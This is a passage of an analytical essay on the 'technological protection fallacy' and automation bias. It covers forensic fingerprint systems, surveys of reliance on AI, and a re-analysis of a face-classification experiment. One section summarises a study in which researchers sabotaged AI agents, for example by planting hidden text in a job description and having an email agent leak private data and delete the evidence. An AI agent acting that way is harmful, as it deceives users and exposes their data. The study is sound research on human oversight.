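# The technological protection fallacy: do people assume that automated systems will catch errors?

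## What the fallacy says and what it predicts

The technological protection fallacy is the mistaken belief that using technology, automation or artificial intelligence (AI) protects a decision from human bias. Bias here means a systematic influence on a judgement from something other than the relevant evidence, usually unnoticed by the person judging. The name comes from Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how experts reach decisions, often in forensic science. Later writers have stretched the idea to cover a second belief, that an automated system will catch errors. They also predict from it that people who get guidance from a machine will check less and will follow the machine even when it is wrong.

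Suppose a burglar leaves a smudged print on a window frame, and a technician submits a photograph of it to an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), a computer system that compares an unknown print with a database of known ones. Dror and Wertheim (2011) report in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* that such systems can search tens of millions of prints in seconds. The system returns a candidate list, which ranks possible matches and gives a score for each. A fingerprint examiner then has to compare the candidates with the print from the window and decide whether any of them came from the same finger. She sees a print in first place that looks like a good match, and she relaxes. She reasons that the computer has already searched the whole database, with no information about the suspect and no pressure from a detective. She looks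 at the top candidate quickly, agrees that it matches and closes the file.

It isn't clear what went wrong, if anything did. She may think the computer is impartial or accurate, or that someone will notice a mistake later. She may also just be tired, or be using her time sensibly.

### Dror's six fallacies

Dror set out the fallacy in *Cognitive and Human Factors in Expert Decision Making*, published in *Analytical Chemistry* in 2020. It is the fourth of six mistaken beliefs about bias that Dror had encountered in years of studying and training experts. The paper describes it as the belief that technology, instrumentation, automation or AI guarantees protection from human biases. *Brain Lessons*, Temple Law School's summary of the paper for lawyers, describes the forensic version as the belief that "there can be no bias" where an analysis relies on instruments and other non-human machinery.

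The other five concern people:

- Bias is an ethical failing, so it affects only corrupt or unscrupulous individuals.
- Bias comes from "bad apples", experts who do not know how to do their job properly.
- Experts are immune, provided they are competent and work with integrity.
- Other experts are biased, but I am not (the "blind spot").
- I know that bias affects me, so I can overcome it by willpower (the "illusion of control").

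Each of the six fallacies gives an expert a reason to think that bias needs no further attention. Dror argues, in a sentence that downes.ca quotes from the paper, that such beliefs keep people from understanding bias and so from taking steps against it. For example, a laboratory that trusts its new machine to be neutral may see no point in hiding a suspect's criminal record from the examiner who operates it.

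Dror and co-authors described the idea in 2005, before it had its name. They remarked that some people expected fingerprint technology to leave human biases "reduced, if not eliminated altogether", but predicted that the problems would persist and even grow (passage reproduced in Dror and Wertheim). In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) called the idea a "growing fallacy" and attributed its growth to advances in AI.

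The fallacy Dror describes is the belief that using technology necessarily protects a decision from bias by itself. Technology can still reduce bias in particular cases, and it surely sometimes does. For example, a database search that replaces a detective's hunch about whom to compare removes one route by which the hunch could reach the examiner. Believing that computers often help with bias is therefore not the fallacy, but a questionnaire can easily fail to distinguish that belief from the belief that using a computer rules bias out.

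### Why Dror thinks the belief is false

Dror argues that people build, set up and operate the technology and interpret its output, and that their biases can enter at each step.

The points where human bias can enter a fingerprint search are easy to trace. Engineers decide which features of a print count towards similarity. Someone in the laboratory decides how many candidates the system lists and whether examiners see the scores. If the print is poor, an examiner may mark its ridge features by hand before the search. After the search, the examiner judges the candidates by eye. As an example of bias in the software itself, Dror cites face recognition, where researchers have already observed it.

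Dror puts the most emphasis on human interpretation. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2018), Dror described recent papers from several countries on DNA mixtures, which are samples containing DNA from more than one person. Analysts with the same statistical software still got totally different results, because part of the work remained human interpretation. When the chairman asked whether this held for simple samples too, Dror replied that a paternity test leaves nothing to interpret and that mistakes there are very rare. The argument therefore applies more strongly where there is more room for judgement, which Dror elsewhere calls "forensic degrees of freedom".

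That room depends on how people and machines divide the work. Dror and Mnookin (2010), in *The Use of Technology in Human Expert Domains*, a paper on the risks of fingerprint databases, distinguished three arrangements, which Dror and Wertheim summarise:

- Offloading. The machine saves time on something the person could do anyway, as when an expert uses a calculator or stores information on a computer instead of memorising it.
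- Partnership. Person and machine each contribute something the other cannot, as when a doctor reads an X-ray to reach a diagnosis.
- Takeover. The machine makes the meaningful judgement and the person works in its shadow, as with a breath test for alcohol.

How a person's bias enters depends on how the work is divided between person and machine. An expert using a calculator still makes every judgement herself, so she keeps whatever biases she had. A breath-testing instrument leaves its operator little to judge, so any bias has to enter earlier, through design, calibration or the choice of whom to test. Partnership is the difficult case, because the machine shapes what the person sees but the person still decides. Fingerprint searching is a partnership of this kind. Examiners insist that the decision is theirs, and Dror and Wertheim quote a saying from the field that "Latent examiners make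 idents, not AFIS" (a latent print is one left at a scene, and an "ident" is an identification). Partnership is also the arrangement in which a person who relaxes does the most damage, because the result depends on her check. A doctor who is offered a diagnosis by an AI tool, or a police officer who is offered a face match, is in much the same position.

Searching a large database is also more likely to turn up a close lookalike from the wrong person, whether or not the examiner is biased. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a print from the wrong person has a one in ten million chance of looking as similar to the mark as the one at the top of the list. An examiner who compares the mark with ten suspects will almost never see such a lookalike, but a search of forty million prints should turn up about four. The machine is good at finding similar prints, including misleading ones. Dror and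 Wertheim cite the fingerprint that investigators wrongly identified after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The two prints were remarkably similar, and it took a search on that scale to bring them together. Dror and Mnookin worried that examiners had to judge by intuition how much more similarity to require. If they are right, the size of the computer's search is a reason for the examiner to check the first candidate more carefully.

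### From bias to errors, and from errors to relaxing

The original claim is about bias. Getting from that claim to the examiner who closes the file early takes two further steps, and each step needs its own support.

One step in the reasoning goes from bias to error, which Dror clearly distinguishes. A bias leaves the conclusion unchanged if it pushes a decision in the direction the evidence already pointed, or pushes too weakly to tip it. For example, an examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed may lean towards a match, and the prints may really match. Errors can also occur without bias. Dror separates systematic bias from random noise, and an examiner who misreads a blurred ridge one afternoon but would have read it correctly the next morning has made a noisy mistake. A machine could therefore be free of human bias and still often be wrong.

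Anyone who believes that "the system will catch errors" goes further still, and assumes that the machine detects other people's mistakes as well as avoiding its own. Some automated systems, such as spellcheckers and cockpit alarms, are designed to do this. But a fingerprint search only ranks prints by similarity, and nothing in the ranking would show an examiner that she had accepted the wrong one.

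In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) criticize the belief about errors without using Dror's term. They list the idea that automation "reduces errors" as one of several myths, along with the ideas that it reduces the need for manpower and for training. They point out that operators have the additional task of monitoring the automation. An operator who expects fewer errors and less work is badly prepared to monitor it.

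The other step goes from belief to behaviour. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes the fallacy as the notion that technology will remove biases, and suggests that this misplaced faith in its impartiality may lead people to rely on AI too much. The "may" is right, because believing that a machine is impartial gives a person grounds to relax only if she also thinks that impartiality is most of what it takes to be right. She could think the machine is impartial but crude, and check its output carefully. Or she could fully share the fallacy and still check every candidate because her laboratory requires it.

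### Four claims and the studies that can test them

The prediction that people with machine guidance will miss more errors combines four claims. Any one of them could be true while the others are false, and no single study design tests all four.

| Claim | Design that can test it |
|---|---|
| People hold the belief. | A survey that asks about it, keeping bias apart from error and "always" apart from "often" |
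| People check less when technology is present. | An experiment with and without the aid that measures vigilance directly |
| They therefore miss errors they would have caught. | An experiment with and without the aid, scored on the cases where the aid is wrong |
| The cause is that the source is a machine, not that advice was given at all. | An experiment that gives the same advice to everyone and changes only its source label |

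A survey can establish whether people hold the belief, but little else. Agreeing with a statement on a form has no consequences, and people who tick "technology removes bias" may still be thoroughly suspicious of technology at work.

To find out whether people check less, researchers have to measure vigilance, meaning the attention and checking a person puts into finding errors. This requires timing people, tracking their eye movements or logging what information they open. Accuracy is a poor measure of vigilance because an examiner may study a misleading print for ten minutes and still accept it, or glance at an easy one and be right. Time can also mislead, because a useful aid shortens some tasks, and people may then spend less time without being less vigilant.

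To show that an aid causes people to miss errors, a study must compare them with people who saw the same cases without it. Suppose 30 out of 100 examiners accept a wrong print that a computer has ranked first. If 28 out of 100 accept the same print when no computer has recommended it, the print was simply hard, and the recommendation accounts for about two of the mistakes. If only 3 accept it unaided, the recommendation accounts for about 27. Showing that people missed errors because they checked less takes further evidence, since wrong advice might mislead people who are checking as hard as ever. And finding extra mistakes on the cases where the aid was wrong doesn't show that people would do better without it, because if the aid is usually right, those who use it may do much better overall.

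The claim about machines is the easiest to take for granted. People also give weight to advice from other people, so an experiment that compares machine advice with no advice cannot show whether they defer to machines in particular or to any adviser. The same problem arises with ranked lists. Dror and Wertheim cite psychological studies in which people favoured the first option even when the order was random, so an examiner who favours the top of a computer's list might do the same with a list typed by a colleague. A cleaner test keeps the advice identical and changes only the source label, which tells people where the advice comes from. Pearson and colleagues did this in 2026 with guidance on whether faces were real or synthetic.

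Even if people responded differently to the two labels, that would not show that the fallacy was the cause. Pearson and colleagues list other reasons why people might defer to AI. A human adviser hesitates, stumbles and rephrases, and listeners use those signs to judge how sure the adviser is. AI output usually lacks them, so people may read confidence into it. Media and marketing also often portray AI as drawing on all human knowledge. Someone could follow a machine's advice for either reason without holding any view about bias. To attribute the effect to the fallacy, researchers have to measure both the belief and the checking in the same people, or change the belief and see whether the checking changes.

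Two other kinds of evidence fit the table less neatly. In a covert test, researchers slip prepared material into real work, as Dror and Wertheim did with candidate lists that working examiners took for ordinary cases. This avoids the problem that people may behave differently when they know they are being studied. The test measures the effect of whatever the researchers varied, so a study that moves the true match up and down a list shows the effect of its position. Case reports, such as the inquiries that follow a crash or a wrongful arrest, can establish that a person followed a faulty system on one occasion. They don't show how often people caught the fault or what would have happened without the machine.

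### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Researchers studied what goes wrong when people use automation long before 2020, largely in aviation. Four of their terms describe ideas similar enough to the fallacy that writers easily confuse them with it.

Automation bias is favouring a machine's output over one's own judgement or over contrary evidence. An examiner shows it when she thinks two ridges do not line up but talks herself out of her doubt because the computer ranked the candidate first. The term sounds similar to Dror's fallacy, which is the false belief that technology keeps bias out. Automation bias is a bias that technology introduces, and a person can show it without ever having wondered whether computers are impartial.

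Complacency is monitoring or checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A complacent examiner may have no doubt to dismiss, because she never looked closely enough to form one. Since the definition compares her checking with what the system's reliability warrants, nobody can diagnose complacency just by watching how long she looks.

The remaining two terms describe mistakes, which researchers can count without knowing why they happened. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice. If the burglar's print is fifteenth on the list and the examiner gives up after the first few, she has made something like an omission error. If she identifies the innocent person ranked first as the burglar, she has made a commission error.

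The fallacy is a belief, whereas complacency and automation bias are ways of acting or the results of acting. This difference affects how much the older research can show about the fallacy. The standard account, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias up to that time, most of them with simulated or rule-based aids like those used in cockpits and control rooms. The two had been studied separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when a person is doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It appears in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias leads to both omission and commission errors when the aid is imperfect. It also affects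 experts, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals.

This account does not require a false belief about technology. An examiner with twenty candidates to compare, a second case open and a phone ringing will neglect something, probably the part that a machine seems to have covered. She might still say, if asked, that computers are as biased as the people who program them.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This is slight evidence against the fallacy as an explanation, since telling people the truth ought to help if a mistaken belief were the main cause. The evidence is only slight because instructing people to verify the aid's output is different from persuading them that the aid can be biased. An examiner could follow the instruction half-heartedly because she still thinks the machine is safe. The two explanations may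 also work together, with the belief determining which task a busy person neglects first.

### When relaxing makes sense

Checking costs time, and time spent checking a system that is nearly always right is time not spent on something else. A sensible person checks when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In symbols, a check is worth making if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the aid is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* is the loss if the mistake goes through, and *k* is the cost of the check.

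Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and catches 80 per cent of mistakes, and a mistake that gets through takes 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes, to put right. If the aid is wrong one time in ten, the expected saving from a check is 0.1 × 0.8 × 3,000 = 240 minutes, so checking is worthwhile. If the aid is wrong one time in a thousand, the expected saving is only 2.4 minutes, so it is not. A person who moves from the poor aid to the good one and stops checking has not been fooled, because checking would now take more time than it saves. She will occasionally let through a mistake that she would once have caught, and an experiment that planted such a mistake would record her missing it.

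Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how large the loss from a mistake would be. With the aid that fails once in a thousand cases, checking is worthwhile once that loss exceeds 12,500 minutes, a little over 200 hours. The loss from a wrong film recommendation is far smaller than that, and the loss from a wrongful conviction is far larger. The same relaxed glance can therefore be reasonable in one job and reckless in another, even if the machines are equally reliable.

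The right amount of checking is harder to calculate for a real task than in the sum above. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to do so for a flight simulation in which automation handles one of several tasks. The model assigns penalties to the ways people divide their attention, then calculates the best strategy for looking from task to task. Unlike in the sum, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. So whether greater reliability justifies less checking depends on what else needs watching and on the penalties the model assumes. Researchers need a benchmark of this kind to show that people who checked less were checking too little.

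People can check too little without committing the fallacy. Failures of a good system are rare, so its users see few of them and have to guess at *p*. Suppose the examiner has worked through 200 lists and found the top candidate sound every time. A system that fails once in a thousand cases would produce such a run about 82 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in 200 would still do so about 37 per cent of the time, so she can hardly tell the two apart from her experience. If she treats the worse system as though it were the better one, she trusts it too much, but only through ordinary inference from thin evidence, and she might have trusted a human colleague with the same record just as far. To show that she had committed the technological protection fallacy, one would have to show that she relaxed further than the record justified, and that she did so because she thought a machine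 could not be biased.

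## Surveys: how many people hold the belief

A published figure for how many people think technology rules out bias is hard to find. In 2025, Dror called the fallacy a growing one but gave no figure. Whether people hold the belief should be the easiest of the four claims to test, since researchers can ask them. Researchers have extensively surveyed forensic experts about bias and the public about AI.

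### What forensic experts believe about bias

Dror co-wrote the two closest surveys. For *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) questioned 403 experienced forensic examiners in 21 countries. About 71 per cent agreed that cognitive bias was a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole, but only 52 per cent thought so of their own field and 26 per cent of their own judgements. Most also believed that examiners could reduce bias by willpower. Fewer than half supported blind testing, in which an examiner works without information that might sway her.

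Zapf, Kukucka and colleagues (2018) put similar questions to 1,099 mental health professionals who evaluate people for courts, in *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Mental Health Assessment*. These evaluators worried more about bias, but they too were less likely to see it as a concern the closer the question came to their own work: 86 per cent saw a concern in forensic science, 79 per cent in forensic evaluation and 52 per cent in their own work. Most also thought willpower could reduce bias. Those with training about bias were more likely to call it a concern, and those with more experience were less likely to.

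The falling percentages are good evidence for the blind spot, and the answers about willpower are good evidence for the illusion of control. Neither survey reports a question about technology, so neither is evidence for the technological protection fallacy. People who hold some of Dror's six fallacies may not hold the rest. An examiner who thinks she is immune to bias may be especially likely to trust her own judgment over the computer's output. Fingerprint examiners who insist that they, not AFIS, make identifications don't seem to be in awe of the technology.

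A survey that did ask would have to distinguish the fallacy from the reasonable view that technology often helps. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, for example, favours methods based on measurement and statistical models over methods that depend on human perception, partly because other people can reproduce them. The survey could describe an examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed and is working from a computer-generated candidate list, then ask whether the confession could still sway her. Anyone who says no because a computer was involved has committed the fallacy.

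### Using AI output without checking it

Surveys of the public come closer to the prediction about checking. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), so the answers concern tools much weaker than today's.

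It is difficult to tell how much of the reliance in the two-in-three figure is complacent, because the figure combines uses that need very different amounts of checking. It counts both an employee who lets a chatbot reword a lunch invitation without evaluating the result and one who does the same with a sales forecast for a board report. The reported mistakes suggest that some people should have checked more, and they include only mistakes that people noticed and traced to AI.

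The survey provides little evidence that people skip checks because they think AI is impartial. Of the whole sample, 54 per cent were wary of trusting AI, and people were more sceptical about its safety, security and ethical use than about its technical ability to give helpful output. This is consistent with people using AI because it works well enough, whatever else they think of it. But "ethical use" covers much more than bias, so the answers don't establish what people think about bias in particular.

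People who are wary of AI must often use its output without checking it. Gillespie and colleagues found similar levels of trust among employees asked about AI at work. If 54 per cent of these employees were wary and two-thirds relied on output without evaluating it, at least a fifth did both, since the shares total about 120 per cent. The overlap could be smaller, because employees who use AI are probably less wary of it than those who don't.

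At the country level too, a low opinion of AI in general evidently does not stop people from using its answers unchecked. Only 30 per cent of Australians thought that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Yet in the Australian results from University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 57 per cent of the workers had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 59 per cent had made mistakes due to AI.

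Four in five students said they put less effort into their studies and assessments knowing they could rely on AI. Of the survey answers, this is the closest to the idea that people relax because a machine is there. Less effort may mean less checking, but it may equally mean less reading or writing, which is what many people want AI for.

### Saying that one checks, and noticing a problem

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said about their checking with what they noticed, using 303 participants who worked with AI agents. These agents are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as email and web search. The participants were mostly young, well educated and frequent users of AI. Before starting, about 76 per cent said they often checked AI output, and about 75 per cent felt confident that they could spot problems with AI.

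Each person then did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or booking a trip. The researchers had sabotaged the agent in every task. In one, hidden text in a job description made the agent write "Universität" for "University" in a cover letter. In another, a tampered questionnaire led it to report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

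By that generous standard, the overall detection rate was 14.1 per cent. It was 8.6 per cent among people who had seen only a disclaimer at the start, 20 per cent with a reminder beside every response, and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work. Of the people who had seen only the disclaimer, 2.7 per cent could also say correctly what had gone wrong.

Li and colleagues also compared the 85 people who noticed a problem with the 218 who did not, using the answers both groups had given beforehand:

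| Answer given before the tasks | Noticed a problem | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI to do tasks accurately (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.96 |
| How often they double-check AI output (1 to 5) | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Confidence in identifying AI problems (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.03 |
| Had a bad experience with AI | 81% | 65% |

The people who noticed something had started out a little less trusting, and more of them had seen AI go wrong before. Their confidence was about the same as everyone else's. The difference in self-reported checking is too small to support a firm conclusion. The paper gives its *p*-value as 0.045 in one place and 0.054 in another, on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. When Li and colleagues split people by how often they claimed to check, there was almost no difference. Frequent checkers noticed 8.26 per cent of the problems and the rest noticed 8.22 per cent. The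 paper is also inconsistent about how many people saw each kind of warning, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences.

One explanation is that people exaggerate how much they check. Another is that they check the wrong things. One participant looked only for simple syntax errors and trusted the AI with the logic, and a student checked the first few items and trusted the rest, so both could truthfully say that they checked.

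Some of the sabotage was also hard to catch even with careful checking. The email agent leaked private information and then deleted the evidence. The travel agent added ten dollars to one company's fare, which users could discover only by looking up the fare elsewhere. The interrupting alert raised detection from 6.3 to 40 per cent for the cover letter, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent for the trip. So detection rates were low partly because an ordinary check would have revealed little. The study had no comparison group working with a human assistant or without help, so it can't show that people noticed less because they were using AI.

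Li and colleagues describe a loss of vigilance over time, in which good experiences make people less careful. They give the example of a teacher who had believed in checking AI output two or three times, but found that this agent "was just fine". One teacher's account of giving up double-checking doesn't show how common the change is. The teacher also seems to have learned from a run of apparent successes, which requires no belief about impartiality. The survey answers fit that reading too. People who reported a bad experience with AI rated their trust at 3.65 out of 5 and their checking at 4.31. People who hadn't had one, or weren't sure, rated their trust at 4.30 and their checking at 3.82.

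A few comments come close to the fallacy. One participant reasoned that AI "is effective and doesn't rely on a human being", which is similar to the assumption Dror criticizes but concerns effectiveness rather than bias. Others took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. Among people who missed the sabotage, those who had seen the reminders or alerts often reported a larger rise in trust, and one said that the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". That resembles the extended belief that the system will catch errors. The belief would be reasonable if the alarm were a good one, but these people missed the sabotage despite the warnings.

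### What people can't report about themselves

Even a well-worded survey records only what people say they believe, which may not match what they do at work. People also often misreport how much they rely on automated systems. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* points out that human introspection is often mistaken, so a practitioner's explanation of how she reached a conclusion may not reflect how she actually did. Pearson and colleagues' 2026 experiment with real and synthetic faces provides a direct example of people misreporting their use of guidance.

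Embarrassment probably lowers the two-in-three figure. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, over half of employees avoided revealing that they had used AI and presented its work as their own. People who hide this from their employers may also understate it to a researcher, though an anonymous form should help. On the other hand, a person who reads an answer, finds it sensible and moves on may not count that as "evaluating" it, which would raise the figure. The figure could therefore be too low or too high.

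Asking people what they believe and then watching what they do avoids some of this trouble. *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) did both with homeland security and emergency professionals in a simulated crisis. "Great Machine" is Whyte's term for misplaced faith in the power of a transformative technology. Almost 700 professionals from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia took part, according to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches. They had to respond to a foreign government's interference in an election. Some faced human hackers, some faced hackers with AI assistance, and some learned that a "strategic" AI program was directing the whole attack.

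Most people who faced the strategic AI became more cautious. They doubted their training, hesitated to act and asked for more intelligence than the other groups did. If seeking information counts as vigilance, the presence of powerful AI increased it. But a small group who thought AI could eventually replace their profession entirely took risks and made decisions that went against their training. Whyte also found that education did less to steer this group towards prudent choices.

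A sweeping belief about AI can go together with a marked difference in behaviour, which an ordinary survey cannot show. But the AI in Whyte's simulation was the attacker, and nobody was relying on it to check their work. The belief was also about how much AI could do, not about bias. Whyte did not randomise participants' opinions of AI, and people who expect a machine to take over their profession may differ from their colleagues in other ways. For example, they may have a general taste for bold predictions, which could make them reckless in a crisis whatever they thought about AI.

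## The 2026 experiment on real and synthetic faces

If people trust machines because they think machines are impartial, they should follow guidance more readily when they believe a machine produced it. Pearson and colleagues, who include Dror, tested this prediction in 2026 and discussed the result in relation to the technological protection fallacy. To their surprise, people who thought their guidance came from AI followed it about as often as people who thought it came from humans. The researchers also concluded that people used the guidance strategically, and that those with a better opinion of AI did worse when AI was advising them. The finding about the source is fairly solid within its limited scope, but the other two conclusions are much less certain.

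### The task and the guidance

Each participant looked at 80 faces, 40 of them photographs of real people and 40 made by AI, and decided which kind each one was. Beside every face was a card with a prediction. Participants were randomly assigned to see cards that credited the predictions either to people or to AI. Lancaster University's announcement of the study, *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, gives examples of the wording. The human cards referred to "100 humans with expertise in facial recognition", and the AI cards to "an algorithm trained to classify real and synthetic faces".

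In fact the researchers had made up all the predictions. Exactly half were correct, for real and synthetic faces alike. Each set of cards had two versions, and a face with a correct prediction in one version had an incorrect one in the other. The correct predictions therefore couldn't end up mostly on the easy faces.

The faces came from Nightingale and Farid's (2022) *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, which used 400 real faces and 400 synthetic ones. Untrained people classified 48 per cent of them correctly, about the same as guessing, and people given training and feedback classified 59 per cent correctly, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. Pearson and colleagues wanted faces that were difficult but not impossible to classify, so they picked 80 of the 156 faces that between 64 and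 84 per cent of earlier viewers had classified correctly.

The 295 participants did the task online for a flat £5. They first saw examples of badly made synthetic faces and practised on three faces with feedback. Four other badly made faces appeared during the task as attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed more than one. Afterwards, participants answered questionnaires about their trust in other people, their attitudes to AI and how much they had used the guidance.

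The guidance was right about half of the 80 faces, so people who ignored it would agree with it on about 40, however good they were at the task. For example, someone who judges 70 per cent of the faces correctly will agree with 28 of the 40 right predictions and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, and someone who judges 90 per cent correctly will agree with 36 of the right predictions and 4 of the wrong ones. Average agreement above 40 is therefore a sign that the guidance influenced people.

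### What happened

| | AI guidance | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right guidance (of 40) | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Agreed with wrong guidance (of 40) | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| Agreed overall (of 80) | 48.4 | 46.9 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 67% |

The two groups did not differ significantly in overall agreement (*p* = .37) or accuracy (*p* = .32). Both agreed with the guidance on well over 40 faces, so it changed some of their answers even though it was no more accurate than chance.

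Pearson and colleagues expected the AI group to follow its guidance more, whether the guidance was right or wrong, because of what they call the known tendency to succumb to the fallacy. They cite Dror's 2020 paper for that tendency, but the paper describes the belief without measuring how common it is. The null result is less surprising to someone who was already unsure whether many people hold the belief.

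The researchers were encouraged by how people used the guidance. Participants agreed with it far more often when it was right, so they seemed able to follow good guidance and disregard bad. On this view, people correct the machine's biases, which is almost the reverse of the assumption behind the fallacy. Nightingale, Whordley and Dror (2024) had already called the results "promising" in a conference talk, *Examining the Effect of AI and Human Guidance on Human Decision Making*. Lancaster University was more pessimistic in 2026, warning that AI tools may be more likely to mislead people who think well of AI, but it didn't mention that the AI and human groups had behaved alike.

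The answers about guidance use are also interesting:

| What participants said | Accuracy | Agreed when right (of 40) | Agreed when wrong (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always used the guidance | 62% | 29.6 | 20.1 |
| Sometimes used it | 67% | 30.8 | 17.1 |
| Read it but did not use it | 70% | 29.6 | 14.0 |

Pearson and colleagues conclude that some people misremembered, because those who said they always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces, not all of them. But the questionnaire option was that they had always used the guidance "to help them decide", and people can consider guidance every time and still sometimes reject it. The answers of people who said they had not used it are better evidence of misreporting. These people should have agreed with the guidance on about 40 faces, but they averaged 43.5, with a standard error of 0.6, so it apparently swayed them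 a little without their noticing.

### Could people tell right guidance from wrong?

The evidence for strategic use is that participants agreed with right guidance 30.3 times on average and with wrong guidance 17.3 times. This gap of 13.0 is large and highly significant, but a similar gap would exist even if nobody had looked at the guidance. Someone with 67 per cent accuracy who ignored the guidance would agree with 26.8 of the right predictions and 13.2 of the wrong ones, a gap of 13.6.

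People who agree with the guidance answer correctly when it is right and incorrectly when it is wrong. The number of times they agree with right guidance minus the number of times they agree with wrong guidance therefore always equals their total correct answers minus 40. People got 53 faces right, so the difference had to be 13. The test shows only that people did better than chance at telling real faces from synthetic ones.

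A simple copying model, which is not in the paper, gives a fairer test. Suppose a person copies the guidance on a share *f* of the faces and judges the rest for herself, with unaided accuracy *h*. Then

accuracy = *f* × *g* + (1 − *f*) × *h*

where *g* is 1 when the guidance is right and 0 when it is wrong. Participants were 75.75 per cent accurate with right guidance and 56.75 per cent accurate with wrong guidance. Subtracting one from the other gives *f* = 19 per cent, and *h* then has to be 70 per cent. So people who copied a fifth of the cards without any idea which were right would produce the paper's averages exactly, provided they could get 70 per cent of the faces right on their own.

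If their unaided accuracy was something else, they must have copied right and wrong guidance at different rates:

| Assumed unaided accuracy | Share of right guidance copied | Share of wrong guidance copied |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 27% | 15% |
| 69% | 22% | 18% |
| 70% | 19% | 19% |
| 72% | 13% | 21% |

People look quite discerning if the baseline is 67 per cent, but worse than indiscriminate if it is 72 per cent, because on that baseline they copied the wrong cards more often than the right ones. The conclusion therefore depends on which baseline is correct.

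Pearson and colleagues used 67 per cent as the accuracy of people without guidance and credited the figure to Nightingale and Farid's study, but they don't explain in the main text how they got it. It differs from the overall accuracy in both earlier experiments and from the average for the 80 chosen faces. Their breakdown of those faces by gender and ethnicity implies an average of about 72 per cent, although the bottom row of the same table gives 71.

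The 72 per cent baseline is probably too high, because of regression to the mean. The researchers chose faces that earlier viewers had done well on. Some of those faces are easier, but others scored well because they happened to be shown to better viewers, and that luck won't carry over to a new group. In the untrained experiment, 315 people each saw 128 of the 800 faces, so only about 50 people saw any one face, and the score for a single face can easily be off by six or seven points. If the researchers selected faces using these scores, and the scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across faces, a rough estimate is that a new group would average about 69 per cent on faces that had previously averaged 72.

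Practice may have had the opposite effect. The 2026 participants saw examples of flawed faces and got feedback on three trials, and the researchers removed inattentive people. The examples and feedback were much less training than the earlier trained group had, but they may have helped a little.

The people who said they had not used the guidance provide another estimate of unaided accuracy, since they saw the same faces in the same conditions. Under the copying model, their unaided accuracy was about 71 per cent. But they chose whether to use the guidance, and people who are good at a task have less reason to take advice on it, so the other participants were probably somewhat less accurate unaided.

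I can only guess at the baseline, but a figure near 70 per cent fits the evidence better than 67 does, and at 70 per cent there is no sign of selectivity. A better figure may already exist, because other researchers later asked new participants to classify the same 800 faces along with 400 newer ones. *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) reused those answers. Nobody had picked the 80 faces for how well these new participants did on them, so the participants' average on those faces would be free of the selection problem.

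Even a baseline of 67 per cent wouldn't show that people could recognise bad guidance. Pearson and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the cards when they found a face difficult. If a participant copied the guidance only when she would otherwise be guessing, her overall accuracy wouldn't change, because the guidance and her guesses are both right half the time. If she did this on 19 per cent of the faces and her unaided accuracy was 66 per cent, she would also match the paper's averages. She would need to know when she was unsure, but she wouldn't need to be able to judge the guidance.

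That may still be a sensible way to use an adviser, and it would work well with a good one. But it doesn't protect a person from a bad adviser's mistakes on the faces she can't judge for herself.

### A lean towards "real", or towards the guidance?

Pearson and colleagues also reported that people were biased towards calling faces real. They reached this conclusion using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how much they favour one response. In an ordinary version of this task, a hit would mean calling a real face "real", and a false alarm would mean calling a synthetic face "real". If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, the two measures are

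*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability (*d′*) is zero if people call both kinds of face "real" equally often. The criterion (*c*) is zero if they favour neither answer, and negative if they favour "real".

The paper defines the counts differently. A hit is a correct answer when the guidance is right, and a false alarm is an incorrect answer when the guidance is wrong:

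| | Guidance right | Guidance wrong |
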